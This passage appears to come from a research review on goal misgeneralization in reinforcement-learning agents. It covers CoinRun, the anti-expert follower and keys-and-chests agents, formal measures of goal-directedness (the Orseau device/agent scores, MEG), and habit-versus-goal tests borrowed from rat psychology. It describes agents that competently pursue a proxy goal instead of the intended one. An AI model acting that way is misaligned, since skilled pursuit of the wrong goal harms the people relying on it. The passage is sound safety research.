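The other reply is that goal misgeneralization deserves its own name because a skilled agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one. In the clearest example, Shah and colleagues' agent followed an anti-expert from one wrong sphere to the next.

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) describes an agent trained to follow an expert bot that visited a set of spheres in the correct order. That order changed from one episode to the next, and the expert dropped out partway through each episode. The paper presents the agent's ability to follow an expert, and to remember the route afterward, as a success. The agent had trained with five spheres but could follow an expert perfectly around six. It also coped with experts whose movements were much noisier than any in training.

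Shah and colleagues report that the agent did about as well as the expert when the two were paired, but when it was paired with the anti-expert, it kept following and did worse than if it had moved at random. The result was so bad because the agent had a robust skill at following, which had looked like an achievement in the original study.

The experiment shows that competent failure can be worse than random failure, but this isn't unique to agents with goals. Any shortcut can do worse than chance if the correlation it relies on reverses. If you tested the wolf and husky classifier only on huskies in snow and wolves on grass, it would get nearly every photo wrong, while coin tosses would get about half right. The anti-expert similarly reversed the correlation between the partner's route and the reward.

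Competent failure isn't always worse than incompetent failure. In CoinRun, the coin is worth 10 points and nothing else adds or subtracts points. The agent that ran to the end still got the coin in more than half of the test levels, and an agent acting at random would probably have got it less often. In Pong, a competent agent that fails can't score much worse than random play, which scores close to the minimum of −21. An agent's skill makes failure worse only if the environment contains outcomes worse than doing nothing and the proxy leads toward them.

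The main difference from a classifier is that an agent's mistakes build on each other. A wrong label affects one photo, but an agent that follows the wrong partner ends up in a new place, gets past the obstacles there, and reaches the next penalty. This is a good reason to treat failures in capable agents as a separate danger. Someone who prefers the shortcut view can still accept all of this, because the danger comes from combining a misleading feature with robust skills, whether or not the agent has a goal in any deeper sense.

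### Where the predictions differ

The two descriptions agree about much of what researchers have observed. Both predict that:

- the agent will fail when the proxy and the intended target come apart, after doing well on every ordinary test;
- training examples that separate the two will prevent the failure if there are enough of them;
- the learning algorithm's biases will influence which feature prevails;
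- hiding the intended target will make little difference to an agent that wasn't using it.

A goal description also predicts things that a shortcut description leaves open:

- If the usual route to the proxy is closed, the agent will take another.
- If something pushes the agent off course, it will make its way back.
- In an unfamiliar layout, very different sequences of moves will end at the same place.
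- If the agent gets better at navigating, it will reach the proxy more reliably, even where that lowers its reward.

A shortcut description identifies the feature an agent depends on, but not what the agent does with it. For example, "it relies on position" is true both of an agent that finds its way to the corner of any maze and of one that presses right until it hits a wall. A goal description claims more about how the agent will behave, so it is more likely to be wrong but more useful when it is correct.

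In Freeway, a DQN agent that crossed a busy road 27 times in a typical game looked as if it was trying to reach the other side, but it didn't cross at all when the cars stood still. The PPO agents' behavior is harder to explain, because they seldom crossed when the cars stopped in the road but crossed more often than in the original game when the cars stopped at the edge of the screen. This suggests they were responding to particular arrangements of cars rather than pursuing a general aim of crossing, although finding out which arrangements matter would take more tests.

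## Computing whether a goal or a rule fits a trajectory better

Two people watching an agent play Freeway could easily disagree about whether it was trying to cross the busy road. Instead of relying on such judgments, Orseau and colleagues calculate whether a rule or a goal better predicts a system's trajectory, which is the record of what it observed and did at each step.

"Agents and Devices: A Relative Definition of Agency" calls a system a device if you describe it by an input-output rule, which gives probabilities for its next action based on what it has observed and done so far. The paper calls a system an agent if you describe it by a goal and predict its actions by working out which would best achieve that goal. Neither description has to match anything inside the system.

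### Weighing devices against agents

Nobody knows in advance which rule or goal a system might have, so the method averages over many of each:

1. List the possible devices and give each one a weight, w, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. For each device d, calculate how probable it makes the system's actions, given its observations. The weighted average is the device score: M_d = Σ w_d × P(actions | observations, d).
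3. Do the same for a list of possible goals u, which gives the agent score: M_g = Σ w_u × P(actions | observations, u).
4. Assume that the system was equally likely to be a device or an agent before you saw the trajectory. Bayes' rule then gives P(agent | trajectory) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The averaging prevents a long list of rules from winning automatically. A long list will probably contain a rule that fits the trajectory, but that rule has only a small share of the weight.

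To compute how well a goal fits a trajectory, you also need to assume something about how well the system pursues that goal. Orseau and colleagues assume that at each step the system takes one of the best available actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. They don't know how error-prone the system is, so they average over every value of ε from 0 to 1.

### Results on a small grid

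The experimenters tested the method on a grid with walls, corridors and four colored balloons. The system was a triangle that could move up, down, left or right, and the experimenters chose its moves. Each of the four possible goals was to reach a different balloon. The devices could respond only to the triangle's last move and the kind of square in front of it (a wall, an empty square or one of the four balloons), which gives 24 contexts and more than 10^14 possible rules.

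The table gives negative log likelihoods (the natural logarithm of the probability, with its sign reversed). Lower numbers indicate a better fit, and a difference of 1 means one description makes the trajectory about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

| Trajectory | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
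| Taking 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Changing targets, if agents have one goal | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device |
| Changing targets, if agents can switch goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

Most of these classifications match what people would probably say. The circles are hundreds of millions of times more probable under the devices than under the agents. The method also classified a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall as a device, although someone might say that it wanted to avoid walls.

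The wasteful 66-step route is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct route, with a gap of 11.49 compared with 6.85. Orseau and colleagues explain that the balloon was hard to reach, which made up for the wasted steps.

A weakness of the method is that it assumes everything is either a device or an agent. It classified the random walk as a device with probability 0.92, even though assigning each move a probability of one quarter would score 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is better than either description.

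The most important result is that the verdict on the same trajectory depended entirely on what the researchers assumed an agent could do. The triangle seemed to head for the magenta balloon but turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. If an agent can have only one goal, many of these moves must be mistakes, and the device description fits much better. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals, with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, the agent description fit better, by an even larger margin.

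Whether the calculation allows goals to change matters for the maze agent that goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the top right in others. If it changed course partway through a maze, a calculation that allowed only one fixed goal might classify it as a device, while one that allowed switching might classify it as an agent. Shard theorists would have good reason to object to the fixed-goal calculation.

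### Ten steps to the right

The result can depend just as much on the list of devices. Suppose a system takes ten steps to the right, always in the same context, such as facing an empty square after just moving right. It has four possible actions, and there are four equally likely goals, only one of which is to the right.

If there is only one best action at each step, and the system takes it in T⁺ of T steps, averaging over ε gives a probability of

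1 / ((T + 1) × C(T, T⁺)),

where C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose which steps were correct. For each mistake, you also divide by the number of wrong actions available. For the goal on the right, all ten steps were correct, so the probability is 1/11. For each of the other goals, all ten were mistakes, and the probability is less than one in 600,000. The average over the four goals is therefore almost exactly 1/44.

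For devices, Orseau and colleagues consider every possible set of probabilities for the actions in each context, and treat all of these sets as equally likely. If the system visits a context T times and takes the A possible actions T₁, T₂, …, T_A times, the score for that context is

(A − 1)! × T₁! × T₂! × … × T_A! / (T + A − 1)!

Here this comes to 3! × 10! / 13!, or 1/286. The probability that the system is an agent is then (1/44) / (1/44 + 1/286), or about 0.87.

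Now suppose the only possible devices are the four rules "always go up", "always go down", "always go left" and "always go right", with equal weights and the same way of making mistakes as the agents. The trajectory has a probability of 1/11 under "always go right" and a negligible probability under the other three, so the devices, like the agents, score about 1/44. The probability that the trajectory came from an agent falls to 0.5.

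Going right ten times therefore isn't in itself evidence of a goal. The original calculation gives 0.87 because its list of devices includes many useless ones, such as a rule that goes left half the time and up the other half, and these take up most of the weight. Watching for longer doesn't help, because after 100 steps to the right the original calculation gives a probability of about 0.998 that the system is an agent, while the calculation with four simple rules still gives 0.5.

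Adding possible goals can also shift the result the other way, toward devices. With 26 equally likely goals, only one of which is to the right, the agents score 1/286, the same as the original devices. With more than 26, the system is probably a device.

### Letting simplicity choose

One way to avoid choosing the lists by hand is to include every rule and goal a computer could represent and give simpler ones more weight. Orseau and colleagues describe a version that weights each device by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length in bits of its shortest program. With enough data, this mixture will learn to predict any system whose behavior a computer could reproduce.

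Orseau and colleagues' method may not distinguish devices from agents very well. You can turn any agent into a device by writing a program that takes a goal and works out the best actions. The device description is longer than the agent description only by the length of this program, however long the trajectory is. They therefore suggest also penalizing devices for the time they take to compute. But the method doesn't penalize agents for the time they spend planning, so this could make everything look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty for complicated goals, which is another choice made by hand.

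More generally, even an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation can't work out what the person values from that behavior alone. The observer has to split the behavior into a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that any reward function is compatible with the behavior, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behavior.

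You might expect simplicity to eliminate such absurd explanations, but three of them are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person values nothing, and the planner just produces the observed behavior.
- The person gets reward for doing exactly what they do, and the planner picks whichever action gives the most immediate reward.
- The person gets a penalty for doing exactly what they do, and the planner picks whichever action gives the least immediate reward.

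Reversing both the planner and the reward also turns any sensible explanation into an opposite one of similar complexity. The CoinRun agent might want to reach the right-hand end and be good at getting there, or want to avoid it and be extremely bad at doing so. Rejecting the second explanation requires an assumption about how agents behave. In Orseau and colleagues' model of errors, the assumption is that the best actions are more probable when ε is small.

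The assumption isn't arbitrary, though. Armstrong and Mindermann consider inferring values from behavior alone, but researchers also know how they trained the CoinRun agent. There is no obvious reason why an algorithm that makes rewarded moves more likely would produce a network skilled at defeating its own goal. The training history helps less in choosing between "get to the right-hand end" and "move right, and jump if something is in the way", because both did equally well in training.

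### Goal misgeneralization by formula

Langosco and colleagues build their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on this method. They write p_agt(τ) for the probability of a trajectory τ averaged over possible reward functions, and p_dev(τ) for its probability averaged over possible devices. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if two conditions hold in the new environment:

- the policy gets low reward;
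- p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ), on average, over the trajectories it produces.

If both hold, you can apply Bayes' rule again to find which reward function fits best. This is the behavioral objective.

They tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid with four kinds of trajectory. The possible goals were to reach any accessible square, or to reach the actual target wherever it was. As before, the devices could detect only the kind of square in front of them. The scores are again negative logarithms, so lower is better.

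| Type of trajectory | Agent | Device | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: shortest path to a fixed target | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization: target moves, shortest path to its old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure: mostly random moves from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust: shortest path to the target wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

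All four verdicts are as intended, but the test is modest because the researchers generated every trajectory with scripts rather than trained networks. For the capability failure, the scripted agent moved at random for 50 steps unless it crossed the route from the usual starting point, in which case it followed that route to the target. Guessing the moves of a 50-step random walk would score about 69, so the devices didn't explain this behavior either. The results show that the calculation can distinguish shortest paths from near-random wandering, but not that it can distinguish a goal from a good rule.

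Under this definition, a policy that competently follows a simple rule to the wrong place and gets low reward doesn't count as goal misgeneralization if the rule explains its path better than any goal does. The CoinRun agent, the best-known example of goal misgeneralization, would not meet the formal definition if its best description turned out to be "move right, and jump if something is in the way".

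### What CoinRun would require

Langosco and colleagues did not do this calculation for CoinRun. They say that sensible weights for the possible goals are generally hard to choose, and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in large, complicated environments. A rough version for a few goals might be feasible, but it would need several inputs that are easy to get in the grid.

You would first have to know how a competent player would pursue each goal. On the grid, a computer can work out the best move from every square, but a CoinRun level has chasms, stationary saws and enemies that pace back and forth, as *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes. The version of the game introduced there no longer paints velocity information onto the image, so a network without memory can't tell from one image which way everything is moving. Comparing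 it with a player that knows the full state of the game would make some of its sensible moves look like mistakes.

A practical alternative is to train a separate network for each goal and use it as the model of a competent player. Langosco and colleagues mention this but consider it intractable, presumably because there are too many possible goals. Each of their own training runs took about 30 hours on one graphics processor, so ten goals would take about 300 hours. *Demonstration-efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2020) is somewhat encouraging, because its method infers rewards from expert play in randomly generated games, and these rewards were good enough to train near-expert players for the full range of levels. But inferring a reward that can train a good player is easier than showing that a player has a goal at all.

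The devices would be harder to choose. A rule that listed an action for every possible image would be useless, because the agent would rarely see exactly the same image twice. You would have to group images by features such as "there is a gap ahead" or "an enemy is close". If you left out a feature that the network uses, no rule based on that feature could be chosen as the best fit.

The number of available actions also affects the result. Games in CoinRun's family have 15 actions, according to *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In the ten-step example, increasing the number of actions from 4 to 15 lowers the original devices' score from 1/286 to about 1/2,000,000, because they now have to learn that the system never uses the other 14. The agents still score about 1/44, so the probability that the system is an agent rises from 0.87 to more than 0.9999,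 even though the system still goes right at every step.

With a well-chosen list of devices, the result on ordinary CoinRun levels would probably be close, since the goal and the rule predict nearly the same moves. In the maze, the goal would clearly fit better than devices that see only the square in front of them, because the correct turn depends on walls much farther away. But this comparison would be unfair, since the real maze network sees the whole maze. A device that also saw the whole maze and always took the next step on the path to the corner would predict the same moves as the goal, so choosing between them would depend on how much you penalize the device for calculating the path.

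### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues avoid choosing a list of devices by comparing a goal with random guessing instead. Their measure is called maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For the mouse that goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, the calculation is as follows:

1. Choose a utility function, for example +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.
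2. For each average utility the mouse could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. This is where the "maximum entropy" in the name comes from, and the point is to assume nothing about the mouse except how well it does. These policies choose each action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). When β is 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β increases it chooses the better action more reliably.
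3. Find the value of β that best predicts the mouse's behavior. Here it is ln 2, which makes the mouse go toward the cheese 80 percent of the time.
4. Calculate the average logarithm of the probability that this policy gives to the mouse's moves, which is −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse's score is 0.19.

In a longer task, you add up the scores for all the decisions:

MEG = max over β of E[ Σ (ln π_β(action | situation) − ln(1 / number of options)) ],

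where π_β is the policy from step 2, which in a longer task also takes later decisions into account. The system that took ten steps to the right would score 10 × ln 4, or about 13.9, for the goal on the right. That is the maximum, and a system that simply always went right would get it too. A mouse that avoided the cheese every time would also get the maximum score for the cheese, because its behavior is just as predictable from the cheese's location. MacDermott and colleagues mention that you could make such scores negative.

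If you don't know which goal to test, you can search a class of utility functions and take the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues both scored the official goal and ran this search on CliffWorld, a windy 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge. They started with one goal square and added up to three more, computing the best policy each time. The official goal scored 37.8 with one square, 21.4 with two, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. More policies achieve an easier goal, so achieving it is weaker evidence that a system is aiming for it. But the highest score found by the search stayed between 32 and 36, because the policies always headed for the nearest goal squares. A narrower goal than the official one therefore predicted their behavior better.

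MEG also depends on what kind of mistakes you expect. When MacDermott and colleagues made a policy act at random 10 percent of the time, it scored only 2.4 for the official goal, although the search still found a goal with a score of 26.1. This is probably because MEG's model treats serious mistakes as unlikely for a competent system, whereas random actions can easily send the policy over the cliff. Orseau and colleagues' model treats all mistakes alike, so it would probably have penalized the random actions less.

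The MEG score also depends on which outcomes you consider. A system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score if its goal can be about its own actions, since you can say that it wants to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as a measure of how much evidence a particular set of outcomes provides about whether the system pursues a goal. They also warn that it applies only to the situations in which you measure it. In CoinRun's training levels, "get the coin" and "reach the end" would score about the same because the two always happened together. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that repeating the measurement after deliberately changing the environment might separate true goals from accidental ones, but they haven't done this.

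### Whether any such measure is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They begin with two variations on the mouse example. If there is no cheese, wandering around is as good a way to get it as any other. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every route is equally good for a mouse whose goal is to reach the black hole. MEG gives the mouse without cheese a score of 0, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that no mouse could score higher there, so the score doesn't prove that the mouse isn't looking for cheese.

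This isn't a serious problem for MacDermott and colleagues, who already say that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't mean there isn't one. If an environment reveals nothing about the mouse's goal, you can test the mouse in a different one.

Another possible response is to account for the system's capabilities. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) scores a system's performance on a scale from 0, for random behavior, to 1, for the best it could do with its own capabilities. A builder who is bad at measuring blocks won't produce the tallest tower, but can still score 1 by making full use of limited skills. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this approach could in theory handle some of their examples.

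Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues' experiment allows a rough estimate of this score for CoinRun. Their agent beat the mindless baseline by 3.63 percentage points, and by 16.20 after brief retraining. If we use the baseline in place of random behavior and the retrained agent as an estimate of what the original could do, the original agent scores 3.63 / 16.20, or about 0.22, for pursuing the coin. But some of that score could come from the agent's skill at staying alive, and the retraining may have taught it something new.

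Rajcic and Søgaard's point about precision is harder to answer, because you can always add another condition to a goal, and the behavior will often fit both versions. A mouse that goes to the cheese might want that piece or any piece, and might want it now or later. The same problem arises in CliffWorld, where a narrower goal fitted better than the one the researchers had set. In CoinRun, "reach the wall" and "get as far right as possible" fitted equally well until Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. A calculation could have compared the two goals only if someone had thought to include both.

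They also imagine two mice looking for the same cheese, each watching what the other does. Each mouse's best move then depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows. This is an obstacle for systems that interact with people or other agents, but it matters much less for CoinRun, where the enemies pace back and forth.

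Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from these problems, and from their objections to looking for goals inside networks, that measuring goal-directedness shows how well a system fits a particular model, not a property of the system itself. The grid results support this conclusion. The same trajectory counted as a device's or an agent's depending on whether agents could switch goals, and ten steps to the right gave a probability of either 0.87 or 0.5 depending on the list of devices.

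*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes a similar case. The experiment gave a language model two equally short paths to a target, one with a useless key on it, and compared the model's behavior with and without the key. With the key, a larger share of the model's moves were optimal (76.0 percent compared with 74.3), but it reached the target less often (71.4 percent compared with 75.5). The differences are small, but whether the key seems to have made the model more or less goal-directed depends on the measure.

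Orseau and colleagues wouldn't object to this conclusion. They call the probability that a system is an agent subjective and say it includes the observer's biases and background knowledge. The disagreement is about whether a subjective measure is still useful.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, give the best argument that whether a system is an agent depends on a reference frame. They argue that you need one because you can describe any system with inputs and outputs as pursuing some goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so. The frame specifies where the system ends and its environment begins, what counts as the cause of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and what counts as adapting to circumstances. For example, the CoinRun network adapts if you count any change of move in response to a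 new image, but not if you treat it as one fixed function that always gives the same probabilities for the same image.

A measurement can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. Once you choose the devices, goals and model of errors, anyone who calculates correctly will get the same answer. You can also compare frames by how well they predict new behavior, a method that Abel and colleagues derive from Dennett. For example, if an obstacle blocked the path of the system that kept going right, the rule "always go right" and the goal on the right would predict different moves, and the next few moves could give strong evidence for one of them.

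This is a good reply to the charge that the choice of frame is merely a matter of taste, but Abel and colleagues haven't defined reference frames mathematically, and they say it's unclear which principles for choosing between them are defensible. Prediction from behavior also has limits. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds on how precisely an agent's past behavior can determine what it will do in a new environment, assuming that it acts on an internal model of the world. Rajcic and Søgaard are themselves open to using these measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions prominently and use the measures only where those assumptions are appropriate. MacDermott and colleagues think that understanding the algorithm inside a network might eventually let researchers identify its goals in a way that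 remains valid when the environment changes, although in 2024 they considered measuring behavior more practical.

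## Behavioral tests for telling goal pursuit from habit

A measure of goal-directedness can use only recorded behavior, and agents in ordinary game levels show little behavior that distinguishes goal pursuit from habit. Psychologists had the same problem with rats in mazes. From the 1940s on, they designed situations in which goals and habits should lead to different actions, and researchers have since tried rough equivalents of several of these situations on game-playing networks.

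*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes habits as well-practiced behaviors that cues trigger automatically, without the animal having the outcome in mind. An animal performs a goal-directed action because it remembers the outcome and values it. A habit in this sense is close to a contextual heuristic, since neither requires the animal or network to represent an outcome.

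### Starting from somewhere else

Suppose a rat always enters a cross-shaped maze from the north arm and finds food in the west arm. It could learn to go to the place where the food is, or it could learn to turn right. Both lead to the food, so more runs from the north arm won't show which one it learned. If you then start it from the south arm, a rat that learned the place will turn left, and a rat that learned the turn will go right, into the east arm. Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, reviews about seventy years of experiments of this kind.

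The psychologist Edward Tolman expected rats to learn places more readily than turns, and followers of his rival Clark Hull expected the opposite. In experiments, rats mostly learned the place when there were plenty of landmarks around the maze, and mostly learned the turn when there were few. Rats tested early in training usually went to the place, while rats tested after much more practice on the same route usually repeated the turn. A result from this test therefore applies to one stage of training, which is a reason to test saved copies of a network from several stages and not just the final one.

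The test also only shows which kind of learning prevails. Rats tended to repeat the turn when experimenters temporarily inactivated the hippocampus, and to go to the place when they inactivated part of the striatum. This suggests that the same rat can learn both.

According to Langosco and colleagues, a network policy that has memorized one path should behave randomly when started off that path, while one that has learned to go to a location should get there from anywhere, even if the reward has moved. Their maze agent passes a version of this test in unfamiliar mazes, where it reaches the top-right corner by a route it has never taken, so it cannot be following a memorized path or any fixed series of turns.

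This test doesn't exclude every kind of habit. Goodman points out a flaw in an early version of the rat experiment, where the only landmark was a reflective disc. A rat that ran toward the disc seemed to know where the food was, but it might have learned only a simple response to a stimulus, approaching the disc. To avoid this problem, later experimenters surrounded the maze with many objects. The maze agent always sees the whole maze, including the corner, so it may have learned an elaborate response to the picture, in which each layout of walls makes a certain step more likely.

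Blocking the maze agent's route when it is halfway to the corner adds little to what new mazes already test. The agent has no memory, so it treats a maze that has just gained a wall the same as one that always had it. We would learn more from blocking the route of a rat that remembers it, because the rat would have to abandon the remembered route.

In CoinRun, a blocked route would be more informative. You could put the character in a pocket that is closed on the right, with an exit on the left and a path from there over the top to the rest of the level. A habit of moving right would keep it there. But a character that got stuck might just lack the skill of backing out, since training gave it little reason to go left. You would need to train a second network on levels with such pockets and a coin at the end, to check that a network of this size can learn to leave them, and then measure how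 much extra practice the first network needs to do the same.

### Removing the target

Another test is to remove the agent's suspected goal, as Langosco and colleagues did when they made CoinRun's end wall permeable. In all 114 runs where the character reached the wall, it ran through it, away from the spot the critic valued most. They call what the actor learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", by which they mean that the critic had learned to value the wall instead of the coin, and the actor learned to move right instead of going to the wall.

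The experiment is good evidence that the actor wasn't seeking the places the critic valued, but slightly weaker evidence that it wasn't seeking the wall, because the far side of the wall was unlike anything in training. A wall on the left and open ground on the right may look like the start of a new level to a network with no memory. An agent whose goal was to reach an end wall might then run right to find one.

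Moving or removing the wall wouldn't distinguish a habit of moving right from the goal of getting as far right as possible, because the character would run right for as long as it can in either case. The pocket would distinguish them, provided the agent has the skill to get out.

### Offering a detour

An agent can touch an object without aiming for it. To measure how often this happens, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested an agent that sought a yellow line in small mazes that also contained an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object on its way to the line about 20 percent of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore treat an agent as fully preferring one object to another if it reaches that object first in 80 percent of runs, rather than 100.

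Detouring to an object is better evidence that an agent is pursuing it than touching it is, because a detour takes the agent off the shortest route to its reward. If an agent makes such a detour, something about the object must be influencing it. An agent that never does, however close you put the object, probably isn't pursuing it. By this standard, the CoinRun agent barely pursues coins, although Langosco and colleagues found that it missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see coins would have.

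The clearest detours come from the game of keys and chests, where the agent went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need before opening the last chests. These detours sacrificed little reward. They delayed it but didn't reduce the number of chests the agent could open, and the training algorithm discounted future reward by only 0.1 percent per step. Opening a chest 20 steps late therefore reduced its discounted value by about 2 percent, and 100 steps late by about 10 percent. The detours show that keys attracted the agent, but not that it would have given up much reward for them.

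The agent did occasionally give up a lot of reward by leaving chests unopened to chase the keys already in its inventory. Of its detours, this one lost the most reward and also looks most like an automatic response to the sight of a key.

Researchers could test whether an agent collects surplus keys out of habit or as a goal by leaving a key in place and adding walls, so that the detour to reach it grows but the key looks just as close. An agent that weighs the key against the delay should eventually stop going for it, while one that responds to how close the key looks should keep trying and may run into the walls. Moving the key farther and farther from the agent's route wouldn't separate the two by itself, because a distant key both takes longer to reach and is less prominent on the screen.

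### Making the outcome worthless

The standard test for habits in animals is outcome devaluation, which the psychologists Adams and Dickinson introduced in 1981. As Bouton describes it, the test has three stages:

1. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. The experimenter gives the rat pellets without any lever pressing and follows them with an injection that makes it ill, until it dislikes the pellets. A comparison group gets the same pellets and the same injections on different days, so it has no reason to connect them.
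3. Both groups can press the lever again, but pressing no longer produces any pellets.

The test works because the third stage withholds pellets. If pressing still produced them, the rat could learn to stop because each press now led to something unpleasant. Without pellets, to press less, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are now disgusting. A goal-directed rat does this and presses less than the comparison group. A habitual rat presses as much as the comparison group, although it would reject a pellet if offered one.

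The test can also be run without making the animal ill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, the experimenters let mice drink their fill of the flavored drink they had been earning and, on another day, of a different flavor. Mice with limited training pressed the lever less after drinking their fill of the flavor they had earned.

Devaluation results also match those of the changed-start test fairly well. Goodman reports that animals that have learned a place are sensitive to devaluation, while those that have learned a turn are relatively insensitive. This makes it more plausible that the two tests detect the same difference.

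Long practice doesn't always produce a habit. Bouton's group trained rats to press a lever during a 30-second tone, and after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, devaluing the reward still made them press less. Only about half of the tones in those sessions brought any reward. Another group received the same number of rewards, but with at least one during every tone, and did form a habit. Reward in CoinRun is similarly predictable by the end of training, because the agent nearly always gets the coin. The agent may still not have formed a habit, because Bouton's explanation is that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once the reward is predictable, and the training algorithm has no obvious equivalent.

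### Surplus keys and useless shields

The keys and chests test resembles devaluation because the surplus keys had no use, although nobody made them unpleasant. Shah and colleagues' game with monsters resembles devaluation more closely because the shields become useless while the agent is playing.

The game takes place on a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. When a monster touches an agent that has a shield, the shield and the monster are both destroyed. Shah and colleagues trained some agents in 25-step games and others in games of 100 or 200 steps, which lasted long enough for the monsters to disappear. They tested all the agents in 200-step games. The agents could see the whole grid, including whether any monsters remained.

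Once the monsters were gone, the agents trained in longer games picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random would. The agents trained in 25-step games still picked up shields more often than a random agent, and got fewer apples as a result. At first sight, this suggests that the agents trained in longer games were pursuing a goal, while those trained in 25-step games were acting from habit.

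The evidence doesn't establish either conclusion. The agents trained in longer games had already played without monsters and had earned more when they went for apples, so they could have learned one habit for when monsters are present and another for when they aren't. A rat in a devaluation experiment has had no chance to learn to stop pressing the lever after the pellets become disgusting, so if it stops, that is strong evidence that it was pursuing a goal.

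The other agents' persistence is at least as ambiguous. They may have had a habit of going to shields. They may have valued shields for their own sake, in which case the disappearance of the monsters gave them no reason to stop. Or they may have wanted protection but never learned that it is useless without monsters, because they had almost never been without them. The same three explanations could apply to the collection of surplus keys.

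With rats, you can rule out the possibility that the animal still values the outcome. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats kept pressing the lever after devaluation but went to the food tray less often. They had evidently lost interest in the food, so wanting it couldn't explain the pressing. The experiments with keys and shields have no such second measure, because the only sign that the agent values keys is that it collects them, which is the behavior that needs explaining.

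The critic might provide a second measure. If its estimate didn't rise as the agent approached a surplus key, but the actor went for the key anyway, the agent would look more like a habitual rat. The permeable wall produced this kind of mismatch. But the comparison is imperfect, because a rat's pressing and its visits to the tray are both behaviors, while the critic doesn't affect what a trained network does. If the critic's estimate treated surplus keys as worthless, that would show the information was available somewhere in the network, but not that the actor could use it.

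### The gem or the line

You can also test an agent with a choice it has never faced. Langosco and colleagues gave an agent trained on yellow lines a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89 percent of the runs where it could reach the gem without crossing the line. This result helps identify what attracts the agent, but a goal and a habit would explain it equally well.

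Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that the game shrinks each picture before the network receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about 20 percent of the time. The agent's apparent preference may therefore have come partly from failing to see the line.

They built a simpler version of the game to remove this problem, with five-by-five mazes, no dead ends, and objects in pure colors that stayed visible. The first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. They then trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the mazes it trains on. Most of these agents strongly preferred the gem to a red line, but several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

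This happens because the network receives a picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is a high value in both red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line using the red grid, the green grid or both, and training doesn't favor any of these. An agent that relies on the green grid will easily detect a green line but may barely detect a red one. With plain black backgrounds, about as many agents preferred a red line to a green one as the reverse, and many had no strong preference.

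Color grids explain much, but not all, of the choice between gem and line. Agents' preference for green lines over red ones accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. One agent preferred a green line to a red line, and a red line to the yellow gem. It can't have relied on the green grid alone, because the gem is bright in that grid and the red line isn't. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may have learned the shape and also had a weaker preference for green.

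This makes "it wants yellow things" a poor description of many of these agents, even though they were good at reaching whatever they chose. A trained agent typically reached an object in about 4 steps, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. Saying that an agent wants things that are bright in the green grid would predict its choices, but nobody would have thought of that as a goal before learning how the network detects objects. Two agents with identical training can also differ in this way by chance.

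### A consistent ranking of objects

Hundreds of choices can show whether an agent's preferences are consistent with one another, which is hard to tell from one choice. Brown and Young tested 108 maze agents, 12 trained on one object and 96 on two in succession. The test used 24 objects, combining four colors and six shapes, and some of these objects were new to every agent. Each of the 276 possible pairs was a separate test environment. Brown and Young ran every agent 100 times on each pair and recorded which object it reached first, if it reached either within 200 steps.

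They then checked whether each agent's choices were *Boltzmann-rational*. This means that you can give every object a score s such that

P(the agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

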